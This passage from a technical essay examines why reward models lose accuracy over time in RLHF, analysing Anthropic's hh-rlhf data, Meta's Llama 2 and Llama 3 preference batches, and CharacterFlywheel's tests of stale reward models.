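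To make a fairer prediction, Bai and colleagues applied the reward model to the conversations that raters had actually held, which removed a significant part of the discrepancy. With the same reward model and raters, a change in the conversations had been enough to make the earlier predictions badly wrong.

Anthropic's researchers also suspected that the sizes of the score gaps were unreliable. If response A scores two points above B, and B two points above C, a single scale puts A four points above C and predicts that A will beat C 98% of the time, when the true margin is probably smaller. To test this, they recalculated the ratings using only which response the reward model scored higher in each pair, and the ratings barely changed.

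The last set of ratings is calculated from the raters' own choices. Since the reward model and the raters were now compared on the same pairs, different prompts cannot explain the remaining disagreement. Bai and colleagues attribute it to the reward model overrating responses from a policy trained to maximize its scores. A change in the raters' preferences since their earlier labels could also produce this disagreement, and the four calculations can't distinguish between the two explanations.

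### What changed among the raters

Anthropic deliberately gave its raters loose instructions to choose the more "helpful and honest" response. The researchers mostly let raters decide what that meant, hoping that variety and the wisdom of crowds would make up for the lack of tight control. They screened raters by reading samples of their conversations and keeping the people who wrote well, not by checking how well their labels agreed with anyone else's.

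Bai and colleagues later checked the labels on about 320 comparisons and found that Anthropic's researchers and the raters agreed about 63% of the time. They call this agreement poor, and it was lower than other projects had reported. The two groups could still have wanted the same things, because two people with identical Bradley-Terry preferences who each pick the better response 74% of the time agree on 0.74² + 0.26², or 62%, of comparisons. The sample may also have been unusually hard, since the reward model's accuracy on it was several points lower than on the full test set.

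The pool of raters was small and changed over time. Early on, about 20 people produced some 80% of the data. Anthropic later relied on around 30 "select" workers, half from the freelancing site Upwork and half from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. With so few people, two or three prolific raters joining or leaving could noticeably alter a week's labels. Anthropic warns that the mix of raters "was not held fixed" and that their quality probably improved, which makes online training harder to judge. It adds that experienced raters, whom it discouraged from repeating themselves, may have drifted towards more esoteric conversations, which would have changed the prompts as well as the labels.

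Anthropic also changed the instructions partway through the project. It sent the select workers a Slack message with ideas for more advanced conversations, such as asking the model to rewrite text in a given style, answer questions about a long document, or be very brief or very thorough, and told them to reward the model for complying. Such a message changes both the prompts workers write and the standard they use to judge responses.

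During the online phase, Anthropic also let its Upwork raters edit one of the two responses. If the edit was an improvement, Anthropic recorded the edited version as the winner over the original, in place of the rater's choice between the model's two responses. Anthropic estimates that this affected less than 10% of the online data. Raters could not edit responses in the base or rejection-sampling sets, so the only set with this feature was also the one with the lowest accuracy.

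Raters may not have followed this guidance closely. The detailed instructions warned them never to reward made-up facts or web links, because the model had no internet access, but raters often preferred responses with links that did not work.

Label quality was difficult to check. When raters reviewed one another's conversations, those who chose difficult topics tended to receive lower agreement scores, because better conversations produced harder choices. Frequent updates to the models also made comparisons "a moving target", the researchers write.

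While discussing a different result, Bai and colleagues raise the possibility that the raters had changed. Their Elo ratings put Anthropic's older models closer together than an earlier Anthropic study had. For instance, a gap of 200 Elo points, which means a 76% win rate, might shrink to 100 points, or 64%. They attribute the difference mainly to a new way of sampling the models' responses. They add that the pool of raters or the raters' expectations may also have changed, since by then the raters had been working mostly with better, RLHF-trained models.

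The idea is a reasonable conjecture, since someone who has spent weeks with a good assistant may find two weak ones equally disappointing and choose between them almost at random. The paper offers it as one of several explanations for compressed ratings and does not use it to explain the fall from 74% to 67%. Testing it would have required the same raters to judge old pairs again, as in psychologists' exposure studies.

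### What later researchers found in the public data

The comparisons are public. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024) counts 118,263 helpfulness comparisons in the training set and 6,240 in the test set, which matches the sum of Anthropic's three sets.

Several groups have tried to estimate how many labels are wrong. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, trained ten reward models on the full training set, each with the data in a different random order, and averaged the gap between their scores for the two responses in each pair. For about 25% of the pairs, the average favored the response that the labeler had rejected, even though the models had trained on that label.

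They also had GPT-4 label the held-out pairs, which they sorted by average gap into groups of 500. GPT-4 agreed with the human label 96% of the time in the group where the reward models' scores most strongly favored that label, 54% where the gap was near zero, and 16% where the scores most strongly favored the other response.

A quarter of labels favoring the worse response is roughly what Bradley-Terry raters would produce without making any mistakes, since they have a 74% chance of choosing the better one. Some labels do look like plain errors. When one person asked how to study efficiently for a test, the rater preferred the reply "That's a tough one" to a paragraph of sensible advice. The average gap against that label was 5.9 points, and a Bradley-Terry rater would choose the worse reply at that gap about three times in a thousand.

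Some disputed labels reflect differences in judgment rather than mistakes. In *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment*, Yeh, Wang and colleagues (2024) had their own annotators review a sample of the data and sorted the reasons for disagreement. Of the disagreements among these annotators, 37% came from different thresholds for the same fault, 29% from different criteria, and 28% from matters of taste. Such disagreements depend on who is judging, so a change in the pool would change the labels. Yeh and colleagues also note that the interface had no option for "both are bad", so raters had to choose arbitrarily in those cases. Pairs of bad responses should have been most common in the base set, where accuracy was highest, so this flaw probably hid part of the later fall in accuracy.

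Song, Watson and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order In-Context Shapley*, searched hh-rlhf for labels that conflicted with those of similar conversations. When they corrected or dropped the suspect training labels and retrained a model, its accuracy rose by only about half a percentage point overall.

These estimates cover the whole dataset. In *Elephant in the Room*, Liu, Yi and colleagues (2024) tested the three helpfulness sets separately. They asked GPT-4 four times which response in each test pair was better, and counted it as agreeing with the rater if it chose the rater's preferred response at least three times. With ties and defective pairs excluded, GPT-4 agreed with the raters on 76% of the base set, 68% of the rejection-sampling set and 55% of the online set.

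They then removed the defective pairs, apparently took GPT-4's choices as the correct labels, and tested ten existing reward models. Seven had their lowest helpfulness accuracy on the online set. The other three were unreliable, scoring below 50% on the base set. Starling-34B, the best of the ten, fell from 80% to 74%.

| Set | Anthropic's reward model, accuracy on raters' labels | GPT-4's agreement with raters | Starling-34B, accuracy on the cleaned set |
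|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 74% | 76% | 80% |
| Rejection sampling | 70% | 68% | 79% |
| Online | 67% | 55% | 74% |

The Starling figures are good evidence for response shift. If GPT-4 produced the labels, the same judge labelled every set, with no human raters, yet accuracy fell by six points, almost as much as in Anthropic's test. The online pairs were harder to judge regardless of who labelled them.

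GPT-4's agreement with the raters is harder to explain. On the base set it predicted their choices about as well as Anthropic's reward model did, but on the online set it did twelve points worse. Chance is unlikely to explain this, because the standard error on about 1,060 online pairs is 1.5 points. The prompt was flawed in that it always listed the rater's choice first, which would tend to raise agreement, since language models often favour the first option. It also asked GPT-4 to weigh harmlessness equally with helpfulness, whereas these raters had judged helpfulness and honesty.

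Anthropic's reward model reached 67% on the online pairs and GPT-4 did worse, so the pairs were not simply too close to call. The raters' choices must have followed some pattern that the reward model learned and GPT-4 did not share. The pattern may have been there from the start. For example, raters may always have liked a warmer tone, which would have settled few comparisons when one response was plainly better and many once both were good. New raters, the Slack guidance or a real change of taste could also have produced the pattern. The editing option could have contributed, but it affected less than 10% of the pairs, so it can't account for all twelve points.

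## Meta's report on fourteen weekly batches for Llama 2

Anthropic's online phase lasted about five weeks and yielded 22,000 comparisons. Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Llama 2*, describe a dataset more than sixty times as large, which Meta collected in fourteen weekly batches during 2023. They list the size and make-up of each batch and plot how strongly raters preferred the responses they chose each week. They also warn that reward models can quickly lose accuracy, but they publish no weekly accuracy figures to test this.

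Outsiders can't fill that gap. Meta let people download the Llama 2 models but, according to Interconnects' newsletter commentary *Llama 2*, gave no sign of releasing the reward models or the comparisons. The commentary put the market price of the preference data at about $25 million.

### How the batches grew

For each comparison, a rater wrote a prompt and two versions of the policy answered it. To make the answers differ more, Meta also varied the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's word choices are. The rater had to pick one answer and then mark it as significantly better, better, slightly better, or "negligibly better / unsure".

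Meta collected helpfulness and safety labels separately and trained a reward model for each. For safety, raters wrote prompts meant to provoke harmful answers and picked the safest response under Meta's guidelines.

The table below shows five of the fourteen batches. Lengths are in tokens, the word fragments that language models process. An example is one response and the conversation that led to it.

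| Week | Comparisons | Turns per conversation | Tokens per example | Tokens per response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,561 | 4.4 | 547 | 159 |
| 4 | 36,206 | 3.9 | 653 | 183 |
| 8 | 95,235 | 3.6 | 670 | 212 |
| 11 | 136,868 | 3.8 | 812 | 251 |
| 14 | 249,356 | 4.3 | 1,008 | 259 |

Meta collected 1,418,091 comparisons in all, more than half of them in the last four weeks. A reward model trained on the whole set therefore learned mainly from the responses and raters of those weeks.

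Meta trained five successive policies, RLHF-V1 to RLHF-V5. It trained the early ones only by rejection sampling, which means training on the answers that the reward model scored highest. Meta later added a second step with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

Touvron and colleagues don't report which policies were used for which batches, so readers can't tell in which weeks Meta introduced a new policy. Meta also had each new policy and its predecessor write responses in the next stage of collection, to check that the new one was no worse. Some pairs therefore compare an old policy's response with a new one's, as in Anthropic's online phase.

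### The warning about stale reward models

As the policy improved, its responses changed. Touvron and colleagues write that a reward model's accuracy "can quickly degrade" if it is not trained on the new responses, so Meta collected new labels on responses from the latest policies before each new stage of tuning. They attribute the problem to "hyper-specialization", citing *ColdGANs* (Scialom, Dray and colleagues, 2020).

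In the earlier paper, Scialom and colleagues trained a different kind of model, *discriminators*, which are classifiers that estimate the probability that a human wrote a given text. The texts were summaries, some written by humans and the rest produced by a single generator at three temperatures. At temperature zero the generator always picked the most likely next word, at temperature one it sampled words according to its own probabilities, and at infinite temperature it picked words at random.

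A discriminator trained on temperature-zero summaries gave them, on average, a 17% chance of being human. It gave summaries from the same generator at temperature one an 84% chance, higher than the 79% it gave real human summaries. A discriminator trained on temperature-one summaries had the opposite problem, giving those summaries 23% and temperature-zero summaries 76%. A discriminator trained on all three kinds together gave both kinds of generated summary 24%, but it gave human summaries only 69%.

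Scialom and colleagues also tested the discriminators on text from an earlier version of the generator, saved one pass through the training data before the final one. The average probability they assigned to the text being human rose from 17% to 26% at temperature zero and from 23% to 31% at temperature one. This loss in performance was much smaller than the loss from changing the temperature, and an earlier version of the generator is more like last week's policy than a change of temperature is. However, the discriminators were newer than the text they scored, whereas a stale reward model is older than the text it scores.

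A reward model could specialise in the same way, by learning what separates good from bad answers in last month's responses and applying it to responses where good and bad answers differ in other ways. But reward models should suffer less than these discriminators did, because they learn partly from qualities such as correctness that matter in any response, while a discriminator can rely on quirks of one generator.

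The experiment's labels recorded whether a person had written each summary, so they did not depend on anyone's opinion. Hyper-specialization therefore results from response shift. If it caused the degradation that Meta describes, the degradation is not evidence that raters changed.

### What the published accuracies can show

*Llama 2* does not report a stale reward model's accuracy on a later batch, or a fresh reward model's accuracy on each batch. Meta may have based its warning on internal tests, but the paper's only support for it is the citation.

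Meta had the data for such a table. It held out 1,000 comparisons from each batch, enough to measure accuracy to within about three percentage points. Meta then merged these into one test set for helpfulness and one for safety, and reported that the final helpfulness reward model was 63.2% accurate on the helpfulness set. That average could reflect 63% accuracy every week or a decline from 68% in the first week to 58% in the last.

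Meta also plots the accuracy of reward models of several sizes as training data accumulated week by week. Larger models and more data generally raised accuracy, and the gains had not levelled off. But a reward model trained on fourteen weeks of labels had more labels and newer ones than a model trained on seven, so the plot can't show how much of the gain came from the labels being newer.

The closest Meta came to a stale-model test was evaluating reward models that other groups had released. One from the Open Assistant project agreed with Meta's raters on 53.8% of the helpfulness comparisons, barely better than chance, but with Anthropic's raters on 67.7% of theirs. For SteamSHP-XL, the figures were 52.8% and 66.8%. Neither model had been trained on Meta's data, so its raters, its rules and its policy's responses were all new to them, and any of the four causes of drift could explain the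 lower agreement.

Meta's reward model was also more accurate on Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons (72.0%) than on Meta's (63.2%). The model was trained on all of Meta's helpfulness labels, so unfamiliarity doesn't explain the gap. Meta's pairs were probably closer in quality, since stronger models wrote them.

Interconnects' *Llama 2 follow-up* puts the usual accuracy of reward models at 65% to 75% and attributes this to training data that combine noisy judgements from many people. Meta's 63.2% is just below that range. Meta did publish a table of old reward models' results on newer batches for a later project, in *CharacterFlywheel* (2026).

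### What else changed over the fourteen weeks

Meta changed the policy, the prompts, the raters and the safety rules during the same period. The evidence is fullest for the policy. Touvron and colleagues plotted reward scores for its successive versions and found that the worst answers gradually disappeared, which lowers the accuracy ceiling.

RLHF also made some answers nearly identical. Touvron and colleagues sampled 25 responses from their models to each of ten creative and ten factual prompts, at a range of temperatures. Later versions still gave varied answers to creative prompts, such as a request for a poem, but their answers to factual prompts, such as a question about a capital city, became increasingly similar. Raters have little basis for preferring one of two answers that state the same fact in similar words.

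Meta deliberately made the prompts harder by asking raters to begin with relatively simple ones and move towards more complex ones that would teach the model new skills. Touvron and colleagues sampled answers to each batch's helpfulness prompts and scored them with a reward model. The best and median scores fell from batch to batch, which they take as a sign that later prompts were harder on average.

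That inference is weaker than it looks because the ranking loss does not constrain the overall level of scores for each prompt, so a lower level on late prompts might mean little. But Meta's reward scores rose with the ratings that three raters gave to single answers on a seven-point scale, so the level is probably somewhat informative.

Touvron and colleagues add that Meta deliberately collected more conversations with several turns. The counts only partly support this, since the average was 4.4 turns in the first week, fell to 3.6 by the eighth, and rose to 4.3 in the last. Length shows a clearer trend. The average example nearly doubled in length, so raters in the last weeks had far more to read before they chose.

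Touvron and colleagues attribute the growth of the batches to having more raters and to the raters becoming more practised. The last batch was 45 times as large as the first. Even if each rater had become three times as fast, a fifteenfold increase would remain, and most of it must have come from new raters unless the early ones worked very short weeks. On those assumptions, the people who labelled the first batch produced few of the late labels, so their changes of mind can explain only a small part of any shift in the late data.

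Meta gave applicants four tests, including 42 questions on which they had to match its criteria at least 80% of the time and 31 questions on which they had to agree with its team's preferences more than 26 times. Anthropic, by contrast, had chosen its raters for the quality of their writing. Meta's screening should have made new raters' standards similar to those of existing raters, at least on the kinds of answer the tests covered. Still, when Meta bought example answers for an earlier stage of training, it found that data from different vendors could lead to markedly different models.

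The documented rule changes concern safety. Touvron and colleagues describe the safety guidelines as "iteratively refined and revised" to cover newly identified risks. They publish no dates or earlier versions, so readers cannot match a revision to a batch. Meta excluded comparisons in which a rater had preferred an unsafe response to a safe one, so a new definition of "unsafe" could also remove a label that the old definition would have kept.

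Safety labels were probably a minority of the data. Meta used about 900,000 helpfulness samples and at most 100,000 safety samples in an experiment on how much safety data the policy needed. So revisions to the safety rules probably don't explain a broad change in the helpfulness labels.

### The rise of "unsure"

Raters reported weaker preferences over time. Touvron and colleagues plot the ratings for each batch, and the share of "negligibly better / unsure" grows while the share of "significantly better" shrinks. They attribute this to the improving policy, which made it harder for raters to choose as both responses became good.

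Meta's evaluations of its finished models support this reading. Three raters judged each pair of responses, and Touvron and colleagues measured their agreement with Gwet's AC2, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. Agreement on helpfulness ranged from 0.37 to 0.55, depending on the models being compared. It was near the bottom of the range when the models were well matched, as when the largest Llama 2-Chat (Meta's name for the finished assistant) was compared with ChatGPT, and near the top when one was clearly better. The raters answered the same question on the same scale in both cases, so similar quality alone can plausibly produce weak and inconsistent preferences.

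But the same plot would result if raters had become choosier. "Significantly better" has no fixed meaning, and raters may judge it against the answers they are used to seeing. A rater who has read mostly clumsy answers may call a competent one significantly better, but after two months of competent answers may reserve that rating for exceptional ones. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic raised a similar possibility when their older models' Elo ratings bunched together.

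New raters could also have used the scale more cautiously than the first ones did, or raters working quickly through conversations twice as long could have chosen "unsure" to avoid reading closely. Neither would be a change in preferences. Even a rater whose standards rise may still pick the same response but choose a weaker label for how much better it is.

The wording of the rating also affected training. Meta added a margin m to the ranking loss for its helpfulness reward model:

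loss = log(1 + exp(−(r(chosen) − r(rejected) − m)))

In the smaller of the two margins that Meta tested, m was 1 for "significantly better", 2/3 for "better", 1/3 for "slightly better" and 0 for "negligibly better / unsure". The loss pushes the two scores further apart when the rater reports a stronger preference. If raters grew stricter, the same pair with the same winner would have been given a smaller margin in week 12 than in week 2. The effect was probably slight, since this margin raised average accuracy only from 62.5% to 63.0%.

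### How a change in the mix lowers accuracy

Touvron and colleagues report the helpfulness reward model's accuracy for each rating, pooled across all batches. The model agreed with raters on 80.7% of the pairs they had marked "significantly better", 67.5% of those marked "better", 60.9% of "slightly better" and 54.7% of "negligibly better / unsure". The paper plots each rating's weekly share but doesn't give the numbers, so the two mixes of ratings in the next table are invented.

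| Rating | Accuracy reported by Meta | Share in early mix | Share in late mix | Accuracy in late mix if only the scale moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 80.7% | 30% | 10% | 80.7% |
| Better | 67.5% | 30% | 25% | 78.1% |
| Slightly better | 60.9% | 25% | 35% | 65.6% |
| Negligibly better / unsure | 54.7% | 15% | 30% | 57.8% |

In the early mix, average accuracy is

0.30 × 80.7 + 0.30 × 67.5 + 0.25 × 60.9 + 0.15 × 54.7 = 67.9%

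and in the late mix it is

0.10 × 80.7 + 0.25 × 67.5 + 0.35 × 60.9 + 0.30 × 54.7 = 62.7%

The average falls by more than five points even though the reward model does as well on each category as before. Anthropic's drop from 74% to 67% was not much larger. A developer who tracked only the average might conclude that the reward model had become outdated, when the batch merely contained more close comparisons.

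This calculation assumes Meta's reading, in which the pairs became closer. The last column of the table shows the alternative, in which the pairs and the raters' choices stay the same and raters only move some pairs down the scale. Two thirds of the pairs they once called "significantly better" become "better", and similar shifts occur further down the scale. If the pairs that move are typical of their old category, accuracy on "better" rises from 67.5% to 78.1%, because that category now contains many easy pairs. The overall average stays at 67.9%.

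Accuracy by rating for each batch would distinguish the two readings, and Meta had the ratings and held-out comparisons to calculate it. If responses became closer, average accuracy should fall while accuracy within each rating stays about the same. If raters became stricter but still chose the same responses, accuracy within the lower ratings should rise while the average stays about the same. If accuracy fell within every rating, that would suggest either an outdated reward model or a change in which responses raters chose.

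### Old labels in the mixture

While Meta waited for its own labels, it trained its first reward models on seven open datasets with about 1.5 million comparisons in total. More than two thirds of the comparisons came from the question-and-answer site StackExchange, and others came from Anthropic's raters and from earlier OpenAI projects on summarisation and web search.

Meta kept some of the open data in the mixture after its own labels arrived. Touvron and colleagues note that the reward model only has to judge Llama 2-Chat's responses, not any model's, but they saw no negative transfer, meaning that the outside data did not make the reward model worse. They hoped that the variety would help the reward model generalise and make it harder for the policy to exploit. The final helpfulness reward model was trained on all of Meta's own helpfulness labels, from the first week to the last, plus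 a sample drawn from Meta's safety labels and the open data.

Meta's own labels from a few weeks earlier seem unlikely to have done harm if labels that other people made, under other rules and on other models' text, did none. The finding fits the simulation by Wolf and colleagues, in which old labels never hurt as long as the rater's preferences stayed fixed.

This result isn't strong evidence that preferences stayed fixed. Touvron and colleagues give no numbers for it, and an average over all fourteen batches could hide worse results on the newest. A reward model can also distinguish a StackExchange answer from a chatbot's reply and learn a separate standard for each, so conflicting labels need not interfere. Meta's early and late batches looked much more alike than those two sources do, so the reward model would have more trouble fitting conflicting labels across them.

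To guard against overoptimisation, Meta also scored successive policies with a more general reward model trained only on open datasets. Touvron and colleagues had not seen its scores diverge from those of Meta's own reward models. A model trained on outside labels could therefore still detect the improvement in later policies, although that is much easier than ranking two good answers from the same policy.

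Meta did find a drawback to relying on the newest round alone, but in training the policy, not the reward model. Up to RLHF-V3, Meta trained each policy only on answers sampled from its predecessor. RLHF-V3 was worse than earlier versions at writing rhyming lines in poems. Meta then included the best answers from all earlier versions, and Touvron and colleagues report considerable improvement, again without figures.

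### Six rounds for Llama 3

For Llama 3, Meta ran six rounds and collected new preference labels in each, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). It replaced reinforcement learning against a reward model with DPO, which trains the policy directly on comparisons. Meta still used a reward model to choose the best of 10 to 30 sampled answers as a training example for the policy.

Meta trained the reward model on all the preference data available at the time, but used only the latest batches for DPO. Its stated reason is that the answers in recent comparisons, which came from the best models of the previous rounds, are closer to what the current policy produces. DPO trains the policy directly on both the winning and losing answers, and there is little benefit in training it to avoid mistakes it no longer makes.

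This division suggests that Meta's researchers thought the old labels were still correct but less relevant to the current policy, as one would expect if response shift were the main problem. If they had believed that raters' judgements had reversed, they would have had reason to drop the old rounds from the reward model's training data too. But they don't compare reward models trained with and without the early rounds, and they may have kept those rounds because a reward model needs a lot of data.

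Some sources of drift remained by design. Meta made prompts more complex as the model improved, targeting areas where it lagged, and used its quality checks to give raters systematic feedback. Prompts averaged 45 tokens, compared with 31 for Llama 2, and responses averaged 284 tokens, compared with 234. Raters could also edit the winning response or prompt the model to improve it, which sometimes produced a third response ranked above the other two.

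The rating scale changed as well. Its lowest level was now "marginally better", with no mention of being unsure, so a rater who could not decide had to report a slight preference. Comparing the two projects' shares of weak preferences would therefore mix the effect of the new scale with any change in raters' preferences.

Meta also discarded the weaker half of the scale, training both the reward model and DPO only on pairs that raters had marked "significantly better" or "better". In the invented mixes above, that rule would keep 60% of the early comparisons and 35% of the late ones, so a developer with an improving policy would pay for more and more labels that it did not use. Average accuracy on the pairs it kept would fall from 74.1% to 71.3%, about half the drop in the unfiltered data. A developer that filters its test sets this way will therefore see less drift than one that scores every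 label, even if their raters and policies change in the same way.

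## Meta's test of old reward models on newer batches

The Llama 2 team warned that reward models become outdated but did not publish accuracy figures showing how quickly this happens. In 2026, Meta published such figures in *CharacterFlywheel* for the AI characters that people create and chat with on Instagram, Messenger and WhatsApp. The paper covers fifteen versions of the model behind these characters, all built on Llama 3.1. Meta finished the first version in March 2024, opened the product to the public in July and finished the fifteenth version in March 2025.

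Raters on this project compared responses by how engaging they were, rather than how helpful or safe. Judging engagement depends more on taste than judging correctness does, so if raters' preferences change within a few months, these labels are likely to show it.

Meta collected the labels in two ways. For *static* comparisons, raters read a past conversation held by a user or an internal tester and ranked alternatives for its last reply. For *interactive* comparisons, they chatted with a character themselves and ranked its replies turn by turn. Some replies came from a pool of policies, and others came from prompting a model to rewrite a reply. Meta filtered out pairs that differed too much in length or number of emojis, so that the reward model would not simply learn to score replies by those features.

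### Four reward models on four batches

Meta added each new batch of labels to the old ones and trained a new reward model on everything collected so far. It then tested four of these models on four batches, dated 23 September, 18 October, 18 November and 29 December 2024. Each model started from the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and gave every response a single score. These are the accuracies on static comparisons:

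| Reward model trained on labels up to | September batch | October batch | November batch | December batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September | 72.5% | 57.2% | 55.8% | 57.5% |
| October | 71.5% | 72.1% | 55.7% | 55.5% |
| November | 73.2% | 74.3% | 72.5% | 61.9% |
| December | 74.2% | 73.5% | 75.4% | 74.2% |

And these are the accuracies on interactive comparisons:

| Reward model trained on labels up to | September batch | October batch | November batch | December batch |
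|---|---|---|---|---|
| September | 60.8% | 50.3% | 50.0% | 51.3% |
| October | 63.4% | 64.4% | 51.0% | 52.1% |
| November | 64.5% | 62.4% | 62.8% | 54.6% |
| December | 64.4% | 63.1% | 64.8% | 66.9% |

Meta doesn't report how many comparisons it tested on or how it chose them. It probably kept them out of training, because otherwise a model of this size could have memorised them and scored far above 72%. Even if each test set had 1,000 comparisons, as many as Meta held out per batch for Llama 2, differences of a point or two could easily be due to chance.

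### Forwards: how fast a reward model goes stale

Each row shows one reward model's accuracy on successively newer batches. The September model's accuracy on static comparisons fell from 72.5% on its own batch to 57.2% on October's, where a model that had also trained on October's labels scored 72.1%. There was a similar gap in November, when the old model scored 55.7% and the refreshed one 72.5%, and in December, when the scores were 61.9% and 74.2%.

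On interactive comparisons, the old model scored 50.3%, 51.0% and 54.6% on the next batch, while the refreshed one scored 64.4%, 62.8% and 66.9%. The old model, 25 to 41 days out of date, was thus little better than guessing. Meta attributes the worse result on these data to a larger shift or a harder task, because interactive conversations are open-ended.

Closer pairs can't explain these gaps, because the old and refreshed models were tested on the same comparisons and so had the same accuracy ceiling. This is an advantage over Anthropic's 74%, 70% and 67%, which came from testing one up-to-date model on three sets.

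The refreshed model also had more training data, but this explains little of its advantage. On September's batch, the December model, trained on three more batches, scored only 1.7 points higher than the September model on static comparisons and 3.6 points higher on interactive ones.

The September model scored 57.2%, 55.8% and 57.5% on the next three static batches, so it lost about 15 points in the first 25 days and nothing in the ten weeks after that. If raters' tastes or the policy's responses had been moving steadily in one direction, the model should have kept getting worse. The sudden loss followed by a plateau suggests instead that a good deal of each batch was specific to that batch.

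### Along the diagonal: whether comparisons got harder

The diagonal, from the top left to the bottom right, gives each model's accuracy on the newest batch in its training data. On static comparisons, these accuracies are 72.5%, 72.1%, 72.5% and 74.2%. Comparisons could have been getting harder to predict even though accuracy didn't fall overall, because later models had more labels to learn from.

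In *TiC-LM*, Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025) dealt with a similar problem in models that keep training as new web pages arrive. They tested models with different cut-off dates on text from each month between 2013 and 2024, and some months' text was easier to predict. So they measured each model's shortfall in each month against a reference model trained on all the months. They then averaged the shortfalls separately for months before, at and after each model's cut-off.

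In Meta's tables, the three earlier reward models score lower than the December model. On static comparisons, the gap is about 17 points on batches after their training cut-off, 2 points on the newest batch they trained on, and 1 point on older batches. On interactive comparisons, the gaps are about 14, 1.4 and 0.5 points.

The reference model's row is the better guide to difficulty because it holds the model constant. The model scored 74.2%, 73.5%, 75.4% and 74.2% on the four static batches, and did best on the newest interactive batch. These scores don't show the steady fall that Anthropic saw. Meta's four batches span only three months, and its mixture of policies and rewritten replies may have kept the quality of the responses varied.

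### Backwards: whether old and new labels conflict

Reading down a column shows whether a reward model still fits an old batch after training on newer ones. The September model scored 72.5% on September's static comparisons, and the December model scored 74.2% on the same batch. If raters had reversed their preferences in between, training on the newer labels should have made the December model less accurate on the September batch.

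Some arithmetic shows how much reversal this excludes. Suppose preference change alone caused the fall from 72.5% to 57.2% between September and October. If raters reversed a share f of their judgements, the September model's accuracy on October's batch would be

(1 − f) × 72.5% + f × 27.5% = 57.2%

which gives f = 0.34, or about a third of all judgements. A model trained on both batches must then score each of those comparisons one way or the other. Every time it agrees with September's raters on such a comparison it disagrees with October's, so across the two batches it averages 50% on them. Its average over all comparisons could be no higher than about

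0.66 × 72.5% + 0.34 × 50% = 65%

The October model scored 71.5% and 72.1% on the two batches, and the December model scored 74.2% and 73.5%. A reversal large enough to explain the stale scores should have lowered these results by seven points or more, but no drop is visible.

Smaller reversals could easily go unnoticed. If raters had changed their minds on one comparison in twenty, the same calculation gives a loss of about one point, which extra training data or sampling error could hide. The interactive figures include small declines of this kind. On October's batch, the October model scored 64.4%, the November model 62.4%, and the December model 63.1%.

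Meta's researchers interpret the columns similarly. They saw no catastrophic forgetting and no conflict between batches. Because newer labels hardly improved accuracy on older batches, they concluded that each batch captured "relatively distinct preference patterns". As further evidence that the labels were compatible, they cite accuracy on a test set that pools all the batches, which rose from 65.2% to 74.6% on static comparisons. But the earlier models had not been trained on the newer batches in that pool, so most of this rise is the same effect already visible in the rows.

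### Whether a reward model can recognise a batch

The calculation assumes that the reward model can't distinguish September's comparisons from October's. If it can, it could fit both by learning a separate standard for each month, as the Llama 2 reward model may have done for StackExchange answers and chatbots' replies.

The reward model's input contained plenty of clues about when a conversation took place. It included the character's instructions and the conversation so far, and in conversations with users the earlier replies came from whichever version was live at the time. Meta released version 10 on 30 September, version 11 on 25 October and version 12 on 25 November, so a new version came out between each batch and the next. If raters enjoyed exuberant replies in September but had tired of them by December, the reward model could learn to reward exuberance in conversations that read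 like version 9 and punish it in those that read like version 12. It would then score well on both batches, and the columns would not show that the raters had changed.

Language models leave recognisable traces in their text. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to tell which of five companies' chatbots had written a text. It was right 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Shuffling the words barely lowered its accuracy, so much of the evidence lay in word choice.

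Successive versions of one company's model should be harder to separate. The classifier told four sizes of Qwen2.5 apart with 59.8% accuracy, where guessing would give 25%, and told a model from its instruction-trained version with 96.8% accuracy. Meta's versions probably lie between these cases, since they all started from the same Llama model but went through new rounds of training on new data. Single replies averaged only about 50 tokens, and the classifier's accuracy kept improving up to about 256 tokens, so the conversation history would have been a better clue.

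Other results are less encouraging for a model trying to recognise its source. In *Beyond Via*, Geng, Dong and Poibeau (2026) had several models revise the abstracts of scientific papers and found that classifiers struggled to identify the exact model when there were many candidates. One classifier's best accuracy ranged from 77% to 95% for older models and from 63% to 90% for newer ones, depending on which models it had to tell apart. However, a revised abstract keeps much of its author's wording, so it leaves less room for the model's own style than a chat does.

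A reward model that could recognise a batch might still not learn to, because the ranking loss rewards using clues to the batch only if they help to predict labels. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, found that reward models do learn clues of this sort. They trained the same small reward model on 25 random subsets of each of two public datasets. Each comparison was in 20 of the subsets and missing from the other five, so they could measure how much better the model did on comparisons it had seen. They split the data by user so that no one's preferences appeared in both training and test.

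In a dataset called PRISM, 21 language models had written the responses. Which models wrote the two responses in a comparison was the strongest predictor of whether the reward model got it right. The reward model had learned to prefer certain models' styles, and it did much worse when the same model had written both responses.

The other dataset, Community, more closely resembled the situation between two of Meta's batches. The reward model did much worse on unseen comparisons from people with no more than a secondary education. Their English was as good as other people's and they talked about the same topics, but nearly all of them had joined in a second wave of recruitment aimed at finding such people. Verhoeven and colleagues conclude that the reward model was memorising this trait through these people's prompts and preferences.

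Clues like these also make the forward results harder to interpret. A refreshed model trains on comparisons from the same batch as its test, and perhaps from the same raters and even the same conversations, since Meta doesn't describe how it divided the data. Some of its advantage over the old model could come from patterns specific to that batch. For example, if raters in October usually preferred the rewritten replies, a model could gain several points by learning to spot them, then lose those points when Meta changed the rewriting prompt. Meta's filter would have removed the obvious clues of length and emoji count, but not the others.

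Meta did find that some of its other models took shortcuts. It had trained them to predict whether a user would give a reply a thumbs-up, and the share of positive labels varied widely between kinds of conversation, such as romantic role play and requests for images. The models could therefore predict the label from the kind of conversation, without assessing the quality of the reply.

Two experiments with the same data would help show whether the labels conflicted, but Meta publishes neither result. The first would train a reward model on December's labels alone and test it on September's. If the model did worse than chance, the two sets of raters would have to disagree about what is engaging, or at least about the features the model relied on. The second would compare this model with the one trained on all the labels, using December's comparisons. If including the old labels lowered accuracy,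 that would suggest a conflict, since they never lowered it in the simulated rounds.

### Three raters on each pair

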